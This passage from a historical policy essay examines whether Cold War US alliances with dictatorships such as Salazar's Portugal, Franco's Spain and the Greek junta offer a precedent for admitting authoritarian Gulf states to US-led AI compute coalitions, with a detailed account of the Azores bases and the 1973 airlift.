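# Cold War alliances with authoritarian regimes as a precedent for AI coalitions

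## The authoritarian members of the US-led bloc and the argument drawn from them

During the Cold War, from the late 1940s until 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each led a bloc of allied states, and the two blocs competed for military advantage and political influence without going to war with each other directly. The American bloc called itself the free world. The democracies of North America and Western Europe were at its centre, and most of them belonged to the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), a military alliance formed in 1949 whose members promise to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all.

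The US-led bloc included authoritarian regimes, meaning governments that citizens cannot remove through free and fair elections, whether one ruler, a party, a monarch or the army leads them. Carpenter (2015), in *NATO's Worrisome Authoritarian Storm Clouds*, points out that NATO's founders included Portugal, a quasi-fascist country under António Salazar, even though Western leaders liked to present the alliance as a league of democracies. NATO existed to contain the Soviet Union, and Carpenter calls its commitment to liberal democracy "purely secondary". The United States also supported authoritarian regimes well beyond Europe. According to Carothers and Feldman (2023), in *Examining U.S. Relations With Authoritarian Countries*, throughout the Cold War it gave anticommunist dictatorships military aid, intelligence cooperation, trade preferences and frequent visits from senior officials, while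 subjecting those friendly to Moscow to sanctions, surveillance and sometimes subversion.

The historical argument rests mostly on seven countries. The table shows how each entered the bloc. Inclusion here means any formal tie, whether treaty membership, a bilateral defence pact, a basing agreement or access to controlled technology.

| Country | Form of tie | Dates of the tie | Type of regime | Years of authoritarian rule |
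|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | NATO founding member; separate agreements on bases in the Azores | NATO from 1949; Azores defence agreement 1951 | Civilian dictatorship under Salazar, then Marcelo Caetano | 1926–74 |
| Spain | Basing agreement with military and economic aid; NATO only after the dictatorship | Bases from 1953; NATO from 1982 | Personal dictatorship of General Francisco Franco | 1939–75, with free elections in 1977 |
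| Greece | NATO member | From 1952 | Elected governments, then a junta (officers ruling after a coup) | 1967–74 |
| Turkey | NATO member | From 1952 | Elected governments, with interruptions by the army | 1960–61, 1971–73, 1980–83 |
| Iran | Arms supply and military advisers; an executive agreement on defence cooperation | Arms agreement 1950; cooperation agreement 1959; both ended with the 1979 revolution | Monarchy under the personal rule of the Shah | 1953–79 |
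| South Korea | Bilateral defence treaty, with US troops in the country | Signed 1953, in force from 1954 | Civilian strongman, then military-led governments | 1948–60, 1961–87 |
| Taiwan | Bilateral defence treaty, then arms supply without one | Treaty signed 1954, in force 1955–79 | One-party rule by the Nationalists | 1949 to the early 1990s |

Some of the years in the last column are judgement calls. Park Chung-hee took power in South Korea in a 1961 coup, won contested elections in 1963 and 1967, and abolished direct presidential elections in 1972. Taiwan ended martial law in 1987 but did not elect a full legislature until 1992 or a president until 1996. In Turkey, the generals forced out the government in 1971 but left parliament sitting. Carpenter regards the army as the decisive power in Turkish politics even when civilians were formally in charge, which would make the period listed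 for Turkey too short.

Turkey had an elected government when it joined NATO in February 1952, the opposition having won the 1950 election. Greece also joined under an elected government and became a dictatorship in April 1967, while it was a member. Of the four countries in the table that ever belonged to NATO, only Portugal was a dictatorship when it joined. When Greece and Turkey later came under military rule, the allies kept them as members, mostly by doing nothing. The United States knowingly signed agreements with sitting authoritarian rulers in Spain, South Korea and Taiwan, and in Iran in 1959. People who cite "the Cold War precedent" tend to treat keeping an ally that has become authoritarian as the same decision as signing with an authoritarian ruler, though a government can defend one and reject the other.

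### Four forms of tie

The ties differed in what they obliged the United States to do and in how either side could get out.

A multilateral treaty was the heaviest form of commitment. Under Article 5 of NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty* (1949), each member must assist a member under attack, but only by "such action as it deems necessary", so each chooses its own means. In the preamble, the signatories say they are determined to safeguard a civilisation "founded on the principles of democracy, individual liberty and the rule of law", but the operative articles do little to enforce these principles. Article 10 allows the members to invite, by unanimous agreement, another European state that is in a position to further the treaty's principles. A country's political system can therefore affect whether it is invited, but Portugal was a founding member and needed no such invitation. Article 13 allows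 a member to leave a year after giving notice, once the treaty has been in force for twenty years, which meant from August 1969. The treaty has no procedure for expulsion. When the colonels seized power in Athens in 1967, the other allies therefore could not use the treaty to remove Greece, and the country did not yet have the right to leave by giving notice.

The bilateral defence treaties with South Korea and Taiwan contained a commitment of similar strength. Each party declared that it would act to meet the common danger in accordance with its own constitutional processes. The treaties were much easier to leave, because either party could end them on a year's notice and had no other allies to persuade. President Jimmy Carter's administration gave Taiwan notice at the end of 1978, when it was about to recognise the government in Beijing, and the treaty lapsed a year later.

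Basing agreements were closer to leases. In 1953 Spain let American forces use air and naval bases on its territory in exchange for aid, but the United States made no NATO-style promise to defend it. Such agreements run for a fixed term, so each renewal is a chance for the host to ask for more in return and a natural time for the country using the bases to leave.

Supplying arms and technology created the lightest obligation. Iran never had a NATO-style guarantee, and the 1959 agreement committed the United States only to such action as the two governments might later agree on. A supplier can stop by refusing the next licence, which quickly affects a customer that depends on spare parts and foreign technicians. But the supplier cannot take back what it has already delivered, and the equipment passes to whoever governs next.

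Most partners had more than one of these ties, and the strongest tie did not always provide the practical benefit. Portugal belonged to NATO, but the United States gained use of the Azores through separate bilateral agreements.

### Why AI coalitions face a similar choice

Training and running AI models takes compute, the processing power that advanced chips supply in large data centres. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that compute is the main ingredient of AI that governments can most readily act on. Compute is physical, so officials can track where it is and who owns it. It also depends on very few suppliers, among them ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the chips, TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures them, and Nvidia in the United States, which designs them. This concentration makes export controls effective. These rules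 require a licence to sell listed goods or technology abroad, or forbid the sale. In 2025, for example, the United States began to require a licence to sell one Nvidia chip, the H20, to China, and then changed the policy (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*).

No single country has everything needed for the AI build-out. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that in 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, China had 14 per cent and the European Union had less than 5 per cent. The American lead depends on power grids, building permits and local goodwill, all of which are under strain. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands make the most sophisticated chipmaking equipment, while the advanced chip factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, both now democracies. Canada and northern Europe have hydroelectric and wind power. The Persian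 Gulf monarchies have energy, investment funds and land where they can build fast.

That study modelled the returns on an identical 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. Its main finding was that the time needed to get the centre running mattered more than electricity prices or taxes. In the United States, a year's delay would cost about $550 million out of a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of hereditary monarchies, ranked first. Projects there take about 22 months from approval to running chips, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. These estimates leave out the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, and a long war would push the UAE down to sixth.

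Part of the Emirati advantage comes from the type of regime, because officials can direct state-owned utilities to put AI projects first and can override objectors. Portugal's advantage, the location of the Azores, did not depend on its regime. But democracies can also build quickly. OpenAI powered up the first phase of a data centre in Abilene, Texas, in thirteen months. The Gulf's money and electricity are also available elsewhere. Norway's state pension fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's main investment fund, and all the Gulf states together generated a little over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, against 4,300 in the United States. Still, a government that wants a great deal of compute soon, outside its own borders and outside China, will find an authoritarian state among the leading candidates and will have to decide what kind of tie to offer it.

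### The argument from precedent

Set out in steps, the case for offering a close tie goes like this:

1. During the Cold War the US-led bloc included authoritarian regimes.
2. Those regimes supplied reach, meaning things the bloc lacked and could not otherwise get: territory, forces, intelligence sites, energy, or the denial of these to the Soviet Union.
3. The costs in legitimacy were bearable. Legitimacy is the acceptance of the bloc's claims and conduct as rightful by its members' publics, by the partner's own people and by outsiders.
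4. The partners were reliable enough, in that they mostly kept their commitments and their regimes mostly survived. Where they were not, the United States had leverage, meaning it could change their conduct by threatening to withhold something they needed.
5. AI coalitions are like the Cold War bloc in the respects that matter.

The argument concludes that a US-led AI coalition may include authoritarian regimes when they bring something it lacks. The first premise is an established fact. The second, third and fourth are claims about particular countries, and each can be true of one partner and false of another. Citing Portugal for reach and South Korea for reliability therefore does not show that any single partner satisfied all three. The second premise also sets a high bar by requiring something the coalition "could not otherwise get". Most defenders would probably settle for something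 it could get only more slowly or at greater expense, but that is a smaller benefit and would justify fewer drawbacks in the next two premises.

A critic can start from the same seven countries and reach the opposite conclusion. The United States got bases in Spain without an alliance, so the bloc could sometimes get what it needed through a lesser tie. The damage to legitimacy came late, and the harm fell first on people who had no say in the bargain, such as the prisoners of the Greek junta. The United States armed and courted Iran for a quarter of a century, and when the Shah fell in 1979 it lost the partner and everything that depended on him. A patron also risks entrapment, in which a partner draws it into a conflict it would otherwise have avoided. And a dictatorship that knows it is needed has less reason to heed threats, so a patron may have the least leverage over the regimes that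 extend its reach the most. The critic concludes that an AI coalition should keep such regimes out, or deal with them at a distance and case by case.

Both arguments are reconstructions. People writing about AI have put forward parts of each, but nobody seems to have set out either one in full. Daily News' *AI is becoming a security alliance, not just a technology race* (2026) comes close to the fifth premise. It compares the American approach, including the Gulf partnerships, to the technology blocs of the Cold War, with semiconductors, energy grids and data centres in place of missiles. The comparison is one of form and leaves open whether the original bargain was worth making. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on AI supply chains, has cautioned against "purity tests" for members, according to The National Interest's *For Pax Silica, Not All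 Gulf Partners Are Created Equal* (2026). The article accepts that purity may be unnecessary but calls for stricter selection and favours the UAE over Qatar. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* treats the fourth premise as a condition still to be met. It says the partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia could become prototypes for later ones if the United States keeps its leverage and the deals have effective governance.

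Among the critics, Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a loose network of democracies that works with the Gulf states without relying on them too heavily. They cite those states' ties to China, their interest in AI for surveillance and the danger of attack in the region. Their argument rests on these present risks and draws little on Portugal or Iran. Others doubt the fifth premise. According to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States relied on non-proliferation during the Cold War, especially of nuclear technology, to limit the number of powers with the key technology, whereas its chip deals with the Gulf aim to spread American technology before Chinese technology gets there. If so, the closest Cold War comparison for a chip sale may be the control of sensitive exports rather than the alliances with dictators.

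Another complaint applies to both arguments. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among trusted partners and restrict access for adversaries. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects that the dangers Amodei has in mind, such as biological weapons designed with AI, do not stop at the coalition's borders, and that he leaves universal participation for later. On this view, any closed group is too small, so the regime type of its members is secondary.

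### How scholars judge the bargain

Hal Brands's *The Age of Amorality* (Foreign Affairs, 2024) is the fullest recent defence of the Cold War compromises. Brands, a historian at Johns Hopkins University, openly lists what the United States did, including coups, the use of tyrants as proxies and counterinsurgencies with enormous death tolls. He argues that officials accepted lesser evils to prevent greater ones, and that the outcome, a world safer for freedom than ever before, suggests they were "on balance, correct". He would judge any particular partnership against its realistic alternative, which is seldom a liberal democracy. He adds that the worse the compromise, the larger the gain or the averted harm must be.

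Brands supports the argument from precedent less than that verdict suggests. He warns that illiberal allies will be "selective or unreliable", because their domestic systems set them against the order they are supposed to help defend and breed resentment that may one day explode. He also thinks such allies have become harder to keep. Anticommunism held the old coalition together because its dictators knew a Soviet victory would finish them. Today's strongmen in the Gulf have no such fear of China and may have more in common with its leaders than with an American president, so the United States has to work harder and offer more for their support. Brands is writing about great-power rivalry in general, but his argument directly challenges the fifth premise, and it is the most serious challenge I know of.

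Carpenter and Innocent (2015), in *Perilous Partners*, examine more than a dozen such relationships and are much harsher. They would judge each one by how severe the threat is, how much the ally helps in meeting it, how odious its conduct at home is, and whether the United States has reasonable alternatives. They accept that national survival or another vital interest can justify an alliance with a dictator, but object that American leaders made the same moral compromise for secondary interests while calling brutal governments members of the Free World. They recommend dealing with such regimes at arm's length, according to the Cato Institute, which published the book. Of the seven countries in the table, their Cold War case studies cover Taiwan, South Korea and Iran, but not the NATO dictatorships, where the treaty also bound the United States to a dozen other governments.

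Adam Garfinkle, who co-edited an earlier study of "friendly tyrants", reviewed the book in *Perilous Fictions, Perilous Policies* (2016). He objects that terms like "sufficiently important" and "not excessive" settle nothing, since officials who accept the principle will still disagree about every case. This seems fair, because the four considerations identify what a government should look at but not how to weigh it. Brands's rule of proportion has the same weakness. Garfinkle also defends the results of American policy in South Korea and Taiwan, arguing that it kept both countries out of communist hands and later helped them towards a more liberal order. He concedes that good outcomes might have come about without the harm and misdeeds, but writes that "We'll never know." This concession weakens his defence more than he acknowledges. If nobody can know how South Korea would have fared under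 a different American policy, nobody can know that the policy did good on balance, only that things turned out well while it was in force.

David Schmitz's two histories raise a different doubt, about Washington's motives. In *Thank God They're on Our Side* (1999), which covers 1921 to 1965, he argues that American policymakers backed authoritarian regimes out of a persistent concern for order and a paternalistic racism that held non-Western peoples to be susceptible to radical ideas. The sequel, *The United States and Right-Wing Dictatorships, 1965–1989* (2006), follows the policy into the years when the Vietnam War weakened the case for it and Congress and President Carter tried to end automatic support. Schmitz dates the policy to the 1920s, when officials already valued such regimes as stable, anticommunist and capitalist. If he is right, the policy began a generation before the Cold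 War, and the Soviet military threat cannot fully explain it. Washington might have allied with some of these regimes even without the hard necessity that defenders cite.

### What the bloc's victory can prove

Defenders of the alliances with authoritarian regimes usually point to the outcome. Brands argues that the compromises were sound because the Soviet Union collapsed and the American bloc did not. But the bloc won as a whole, and for many reasons, including the size of the Western economies and the failures of the Soviet one. A winning coalition can include partners who helped, partners who made no difference and partners who did harm that the others outweighed, so the victory doesn't show whether any particular partner helped.

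For example, the outcome of the Cold War does not settle whether the bloc needed Iran. The Shah fell in 1979, a decade before the Berlin Wall, and the bloc won without him. A critic can take this as evidence that Iran was never necessary, but a defender can answer that Iran had been an ally on the Soviet Union's southern border through the years when it mattered most, and that losing it in 1955 would have done more damage.

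A fair test requires asking, for each country, what the bloc would have lacked if it had offered a weaker tie, or none, and whether it could have found the same thing elsewhere. For most of the seven, there is no controlled comparison. The closest is between Portugal and Spain, neighbouring dictatorships that both let American forces use their territory, Portugal as a NATO member and Spain, for almost thirty years, from outside the alliance.

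## What access to territory was worth: Portugal, Spain and the Azores

Comparing Portugal with Spain requires splitting reach into three parts, because a patron can get some of them for less in return than others. Access is permission for the patron's forces to use a partner's bases, ports or airspace. Contributed forces are the troops, ships and aircraft the partner would bring to a war. Denial means preventing the rival from controlling the partner's territory.

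A government can rent access to territory. To get another country to contribute forces, it usually has to promise mutual defence, since few countries will commit an army to a patron that won't defend them. Denying a regime to a rival may require no payment or promise if the regime would never side with that rival anyway.

Portugal was valuable to NATO almost entirely for access to its territory. According to *Accommodating and Confronting the Portuguese Dictatorship within NATO, 1970-1974*, its government was reluctant to commit major forces to the defence of central Europe, and its main military contribution was the possible use of its ports and bases. Turkey, by comparison, contributed 750,000 troops. Denying Portuguese territory to the Soviet Union added little value, because there was little risk that Salazar, a fierce anticommunist, would offer it. That risk looked serious only after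 army officers overthrew the dictatorship in 1974. The Pentagon then made contingency plans to take over the Azores if communists gained control of Portugal, as AFP reported in *US had plans to take over Azores in 1975* (2010).

### The Azores before and after the treaty

The Azores are an Atlantic archipelago, about a third of the way from Lisbon to New York by NATO's reckoning. In 1949 the United States kept relatively few troops in Europe, so any plan to defend the continent depended on bringing men and equipment across the ocean after a war began. The propeller-driven transports of the time could not cross non-stop with a worthwhile load. Refueling in the islands let them carry less fuel and more cargo. The islands were also a good base for aircraft hunting submarines along the sea lanes.

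American forces were in the Azores well before NATO existed. Portugal was neutral in the Second World War, but Salazar signed agreements on the islands with Britain in 1943 and with the United States in 1944. According to the Nautilus Institute (2012), the British left in early 1946 and the Americans moved their operations to Terceira, the island with Lajes air base. In May 1946 the United States returned control of the facilities to Portugal but kept transit rights for military aircraft, and the right to station personnel for 18 months. In February 1948 the two governments extended these rights for three years. So when the allies signed the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949, the United States could already use Lajes for almost two more years. It lacked a long-term arrangement, and the treaty provided a basis for one, the defence agreement of September 1951.

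Salazar's government bargained hard before signing the treaty. The American and British governments had assured Portugal that the treaty would not provide for peacetime bases and that no member would have to grant facilities without its full consent. In a memorandum of 8 March 1949, the Portuguese replied that they gave these assurances "absolute value", so that no later rule or procedure could weaken them. *The Ambassador in Portugal (MacVeagh) to the Secretary of State* (MacVeagh, 1949), a telegram published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States* series, contains a translation of the memorandum.

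Portugal also worried about the treaty's length. According to the memorandum, only the Soviet Union was likely to attack anyone in the next few years, but over twenty years other wars might break out in Europe, and Portugal did not want to join them. Here the weaker party feared entrapment, which people usually discuss as a danger to the patron.

Lisbon made two requests that went further, and the allies refused both, according to NATO's own account. It wanted the alliance to cover its colonies, but the Americans had offered only to consult if someone threatened a colony, with no obligation to defend it. It also wanted the allies to bring in Spain, arguing that the Iberian Peninsula was a single strategic unit and that a defensive line at the Pyrenees would protect Portugal too. It warned that a major political change in Madrid would soon produce an extremist government. Portugal had its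 own 1939 pact with Spain, and it signed the North Atlantic Treaty only after talks with Madrid had satisfied it that the two commitments were compatible, as its foreign minister told the Americans in a conversation whose record is now at the Truman Library.

Salazar therefore joined NATO without getting either of the things he had asked for. NATO's account still describes accession as a diplomatic victory for the regime, because it brought prestige abroad and some stability at home. He had also kept control over peacetime bases, which seemed a minor point of sovereignty in 1949 but became his strongest bargaining advantage.

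### Kennedy's retreat over Angola

John F. Kennedy had promised as a candidate that the United States would stop trading its votes on colonial questions for other gains. Rodrigues's *About-Face* describes how quickly Kennedy's government acted. A task force of Democratic senators, along with the president's brother Edward, advised that silence on Portuguese Africa was a liability "far outweighing any short-term strategic considerations", meaning mainly the Azores. In February 1961 armed Angolans attacked the prisons in Luanda. On 7 March the American ambassador urged Salazar to move his African territories towards self-determination and offered aid to help pay for it. Salazar listened calmly and replied that nobody could be Portugal's ally in Europe and its enemy in Africa.

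Later that month the United States voted in the Security Council for a resolution that called for reforms in Angola and would have set up an inquiry. The Soviet Union, Ceylon, Liberia and the United Arab Republic (a union led by Egypt) also voted for it. Britain, France and four others abstained, and the resolution failed.

The agreement on peacetime use of Lajes ran out on 31 December 1962. Nogueira (2026), in *Where the Atlantic Measured Power*, writes that Salazar hoped to use the expiry to halt Kennedy's African policy. The Americans understood this. Dean Rusk (1962), in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Kennedy*, called American interest in the islands "the only lever" the Portuguese had. He listed Portugal's grievances: the votes, the public criticism, official meetings with the Angolan rebel leader Holden Roberto and scholarships for exiled African students. He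 proposed asking for a simple five-year extension and keeping Africa out of the talks, but admitted that Portugal might not allow it.

Rusk also said that if the talks failed, the United States would keep wartime use of the Azores and the right of transit for as long as NATO lasted, but would lose the right to station tankers, equipment and people there in peacetime. This is the clearest statement I know of what Portugal's NATO membership provided by itself and what required a separate bargain.

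Portugal used access to the bases as leverage only sparingly. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington asked it to declare its solidarity formally and make the bases available. According to CEI-Iscte, a Lisbon research centre, Portugal issued its statement only within NATO and did not mention the Azores. The centre dates the change in American policy to that year. From then on, the American delegation at the United Nations abstained on resolutions about the Portuguese territories or voted against them.

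In the White House's *Last conversation with the President before NATO meeting of December 1962* (1962), McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, recorded Rusk's view that the United States could not become "a satellite of Portugal because of any base, even the Azores". Rusk wanted to threaten stronger public criticism, and Kennedy agreed. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought the armed forces could cope with losing the islands, though he expected the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to disagree. Salazar then let the agreement lapse and allowed the Americans to stay from day to day. This was shrewd, because expelling them would have left him with nothing to threaten, while an arrangement he could end at any moment kept them careful.

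A note to *Letter From Secretary of Defense McNamara to Secretary of State Rusk* summarises the Joint Chiefs' assessment of July 1963. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, American needs in the Azores were of "primary strategic importance" compared with those in sub-Saharan Africa. The United States should therefore resist strong measures against Portugal at the United Nations, which would also avoid "further poisoning" the alliance. McNamara was more even-handed and pointed to competing American interests in Africa. The United States also had military facilities there, including a communications station in Ethiopia for which there was no practical alternative, and it wanted to keep the Soviet bloc from gaining a foothold on the continent.

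Later that summer Kennedy asked what would happen if the United States lost the base at Lajes. McNamara replied, in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, that the services would manage without it. Aircraft had longer ranges than in 1949, and average monthly landings at Lajes had fallen from 537 in the year to March 1962 to 442 over the next fifteen months. Transports could fly by way of Newfoundland and Scotland, fighters could refuel in the air, and submarine-hunting aircraft could move to Rota in Spain. But a route through the South Atlantic would waste about half the airlift's capacity.

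McNamara and the Chiefs were partly measuring different things. The routine traffic through Lajes was replaceable, but the base was also part of twenty contingency plans for Africa and the Middle East. Moving one division and its air support would take about 2,800 landings in thirty days, more than six times the recent monthly average. Access to Lajes would help the United States respond to a crisis outside Europe. This was a real benefit, but it was hard to weigh against Angolan self-determination because its value depended on a war that might never come.

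It is hard to say how much of Kennedy's retreat the base explains. *Accommodating and Confronting the Portuguese Dictatorship within NATO* attributes his decision not to challenge Portugal through the alliance to a combination of the Azores, British and French lobbying, and the need for Western unity during the Berlin crisis of 1961. American officials repeatedly mentioned the base in their own papers, so it probably weighed most with them. But Britain and France had their own reasons for protecting a fellow colonial power, and Kennedy would have faced their objections even if the United States had not needed the base.

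### Allied arms in the African wars

The fighting that began in Angola spread to Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique, and Portugal used equipment in these wars that its allies had designated for NATO. African and communist governments at the United Nations accused the whole alliance of complicity. In 1966 State Department officials traced fragments of bazooka rockets from an incident on the border between Angola and Zambia to a batch of 15,066 rocket motors that a Colorado company had made in 1952. Such a trace can embarrass the supplier even though it doesn't show how the weapon got there.

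The Norwegian and Canadian governments briefly drafted proposals to expel Portugal in the early 1960s. Objections grew louder after 1970. *Accommodating and Confronting the Portuguese Dictatorship within NATO, 1970-1974* describes how Norway's parliament instructed its foreign minister in April 1971 to raise the colonial wars in NATO, which he did when the allies met in Lisbon that year. Denmark's foreign minister criticised the wars openly. In the Netherlands, the Labour party campaigned in 1972 on leaving the alliance if Portugal was still a member four years later, and it led the government from 1973. These countries shared the blame for Portugal's conduct but had no part in the bilateral deal over Lajes.

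The larger allies blocked every attempt to act against Portugal. West Germany had spent more than 140 million marks on an air base at Beja in southern Portugal, and France had a missile-tracking station in the Azores. The United States, Britain, France and West Germany also feared that action against Portugal would set a precedent for Greece and Turkey, whose territory mattered more than Portugal's, and would distract from negotiations with the Soviet Union. They even worried that Portugal might leave the alliance. Joseph Luns, shortly before he became NATO's secretary-general, said publicly that the alliance could not do without Portugal, and that Portugal had less need of the alliance.

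That seems to me an overstatement, given what McNamara had found in 1963, and the calculation left out how Portugal's wars were harming the bloc's interests in Africa. In November 1970 disguised Portuguese troops invaded Guinea-Conakry and tried but failed to overthrow its president, Ahmed Sékou Touré, who supported the rebels in neighbouring Guinea-Bissau. Sékou Touré asked Moscow for protection, and the Soviet Union sent a naval task force to the West African coast. The bloc valued Portugal for its position in the Atlantic, but Portugal's attack had given the Soviet navy a reason to operate in another part of that ocean.

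By then the United States needed Lajes less than before, because its transport aircraft could fly further and it had begun storing equipment in Europe in advance. Richard Nixon's government still wanted something firmer than day-to-day permission. In December 1971 the United States and Portugal signed an agreement that ran until February 1974, so the base was available, at least on paper, when the contingency that planners had imagined arose.

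### The airlift of October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Four days later the Soviet Union began flying weapons to the Arab side, and on 12 October, with Israel short of supplies, Nixon ordered an American airlift. His officials asked Portugal for permission to refuel at Lajes.

In return for Portugal's help, Foreign Minister Rui Patrício asked for surface-to-air missiles for use in Portuguese Guinea and general political support, according to the Office of the Historian's *Portugal, 1973–1976*. Nixon replied to Marcelo Caetano, Salazar's successor, that he would not bargain and could not supply the weapons, in a letter included in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 203571 From the Department of State to the Embassy in Portugal*. He offered to consult about joint steps if Portugal suffered terrorism or an oil boycott as a result of helping. He also warned that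 if Portugal did not help, the United States would have to "adopt measures which cannot but hurt our relationship".

Caetano gave way the same day. He replied that he did not wish to force Nixon into "violent measures" and was relying on the president's word that Portugal would not be left defenceless (Office of the Historian, *Telegram 203651 From the Department of State to the Embassy in Portugal*). He had overruled Patrício, who told the embassy he was extremely unhappy.

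The Comptroller General of the United States reported in *Airlift Operations Of The Military Airlift Command* (1975) that the air force could not get diplomatic clearance to use its customary bases in Britain, Spain, Italy, Greece and Turkey. Four of these countries belonged to NATO, and the five included both democracies (Britain and Italy) and dictatorships (Spain and Greece), so neither NATO membership nor type of regime predicted who would help. Flights from West Germany had to go west to the Azores before turning back towards Israel.

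According to the same audit, 569 flights delivered 22,497 short tons over 33 days. The C-5, the largest transport, carried 73 tons on average. Without a stop on the way, it could have carried only 33 tons and might not have been able to return, and the smaller C-141 could not have made the trip at all. At 33 tons each, the 147 C-5 flights would have delivered about 4,850 tons, a little over a fifth of what arrived. The air force could have flown more C-5 flights, but without Lajes the airlift would clearly have been much smaller.

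The airlift's effect on the outcome of the war is less certain. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nickel Grass* (1998) calls it a key to the Israeli victory, because it ended the need to ration ammunition and let Israel go on the offensive. The auditors, however, found that only 39 per cent of the airlifted cargo arrived before the cease-fire agreement of 24 October, and that ships eventually carried about 74 per cent of all the supplies. They judged that the tanks and other oversized equipment flown in had no decisive effect. The case for the ammunition is stronger, since the first C-5 landed with 97 tons of howitzer shells when Israeli stocks were very low.

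Portugal got little in return for its favour to Washington. Arab states imposed a total oil embargo, as Patrício told Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, in December. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* of their meeting shows that Patrício asked for anti-aircraft missiles and transport planes, and offered to keep any agreement secret. Kissinger was willing to explore supplying weapons without publicity, perhaps through Israel, but warned that it would be very difficult. By March 1974 the talks on renewing the base agreement had gone so badly that the Portuguese ambassador suggested announcing their failure. Five weeks later, army officers exhausted by the African wars overthrew Caetano. The embargo had added inflation and unrest in the preceding months, so helping Washington may have weakened his regime.

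The new government let the Americans stay at Lajes even though the agreement had expired. In April 1975 the prime minister, Vasco Gonçalves, promised to honour Portugal's NATO commitments but barred the use of the base to supply Israel in another war, according to Papers Past's *Restriction on U.S. air base*, a press report from the time. The US Air Force made in-flight refuelling standard for its transports so that they could operate without a forward base.

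### What Spain obtained without membership

The European democracies refused to admit Spain to NATO under Franco, who had taken power with the help of Hitler and Mussolini. American officials still wanted to use Spanish territory. Papers in the Office of the Historian's *Interest of the United States in the participation of Spain* show that by 1951 they were considering both NATO membership for Spain and other military arrangements. They settled for leasing bases under the Pact of Madrid of September 1953, which comprised three agreements on defence, military assistance and economic aid. The pact gave Franco aid and ended much of his diplomatic isolation.

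When the United States and Spain renewed their arrangement in 1970, the Spanish repeatedly said that they most wanted a security guarantee. The Americans refused, so Spain asked for military equipment instead. The State Department explained this to its ambassador in Lisbon (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Portugal*) because Patrício, Portugal's foreign minister, kept demanding similar terms for the Azores. The department argued that Spain was being paid "in lieu of" a guarantee, whereas Portugal had had one for over twenty years. Patrício also believed the Spanish package was worth $500 million, but the appropriated funds came to $64 million over five years, including $35 million to modernise radar facilities used largely by American forces.

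Access did not require membership. The United States had access to bases in the Azores for five years before NATO existed, and in Spain while Spain was outside the alliance. Even in Portugal, the treaty covered only wartime use and transit. A defender of Portugal's admission can fairly argue that these rights mattered most in 1949, and that Salazar might have stopped renewing the peacetime lease if NATO had refused him a seat. But he had renewed it in 1948, when no treaty was in prospect, and Franco's example suggests that a dictator who feared communism would accept much less than full membership.

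NATO membership also changed what each ruler could ask for in return for bases. The Americans could tell Portugal that allies do not charge each other rent, and as late as September 1973 *Memorandum From the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Pickering)* recommended asking for Lajes free of charge. Portugal did receive military and economic aid, though when an American panel complained in 1963 that Spain and Portugal were already more than adequately compensated for bases, the Portuguese embassy pointed out that the Azores had been rent-free since 1951, according to Papers Past's *Aid-Bases Deal*. Salazar mainly wanted American restraint over Africa. The base gave the Americans a reason to hold back, and Portugal's membership meant that any punishment would split the alliance. Franco lacked the protection of membership, but he also had less need of it because he had no large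 colonial war.

Whether a ruler could refuse access depended more on when the base agreement expired than on the treaty, but each ruler had less leverage because the United States could also use the other's bases. McNamara's plan for losing the Azores relied on the Spanish base at Rota, and he warned that losing the Spanish bases as well would create further problems. The two dictators never withdrew access together, though that would have been their strongest move.

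In October 1973, NATO's security guarantee did not help Portugal resist American pressure to let the airlift to Israel use the Azores. Caetano was fighting three wars in Africa with few allies left, and he could not risk losing the United States, the most powerful of them. Franco, who had never received the security guarantee he wanted, refused to let the airlift use Spanish bases, and the Americans kept their forces in Spain anyway.

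## What tolerating a dictatorship cost in legitimacy: the Greek junta in NATO

The northern allies' quarrel within NATO was about Greece as well as Portugal's wars. Greece, unlike Portugal, had joined as a democracy, which its own officers later overthrew. According to *Accommodating and Confronting the Portuguese Dictatorship within NATO, 1970-1974*, British officials relied on this difference in June 1973, when they prepared for a visit by the new Dutch foreign minister, Max van der Stoel. If he asked why they criticised the regime in Athens but not the one in Lisbon, they would answer that the allies had accepted Portugal knowing it was not a democracy. That defence did not apply to Greece, so Greece is the harder test of how much legitimacy a bloc loses by keeping an authoritarian member.

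### Whose acceptance matters

The bloc's legitimacy depends on four audiences accepting its claims and conduct as rightful. Each can hurt the bloc in a different way if it stops accepting them.

Voters in democratic member states elect the parliaments that vote on defence budgets, arms transfers and, ultimately, membership. The partner's people have no such power while the dictatorship lasts, so they are easy to ignore. But if the regime falls, its successor may have to answer to them, and the bloc will ask that successor for the same bases and troops.

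Neutral states can vote against the bloc at the United Nations, expel its diplomats or turn to its rival for protection. West Germany's ties to Portugal damaged its relations with Guinea. After the Portuguese raid on Conakry in 1970, Guinea accused the West German embassy of helping the attackers, expelled the West Germans living in the country and broke off relations.

An alliance that tolerates a dictatorship gives its adversary, which never accepted the alliance's claims, an argument against it. In the early 1970s Western governments were pressing the Soviet bloc on human rights in talks on European security, and Peter Dankert, a Dutch member of NATO's parliamentary assembly, pointed out how odd this looked when some allies burned books and imprisoned people without trial. The Soviet government itself had few scruples about the colonels. An American intelligence note from December 1969,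 cited by the historian Konstantina Maragkou, reported that Moscow wanted good relations with them.

### The coup and the partial embargo

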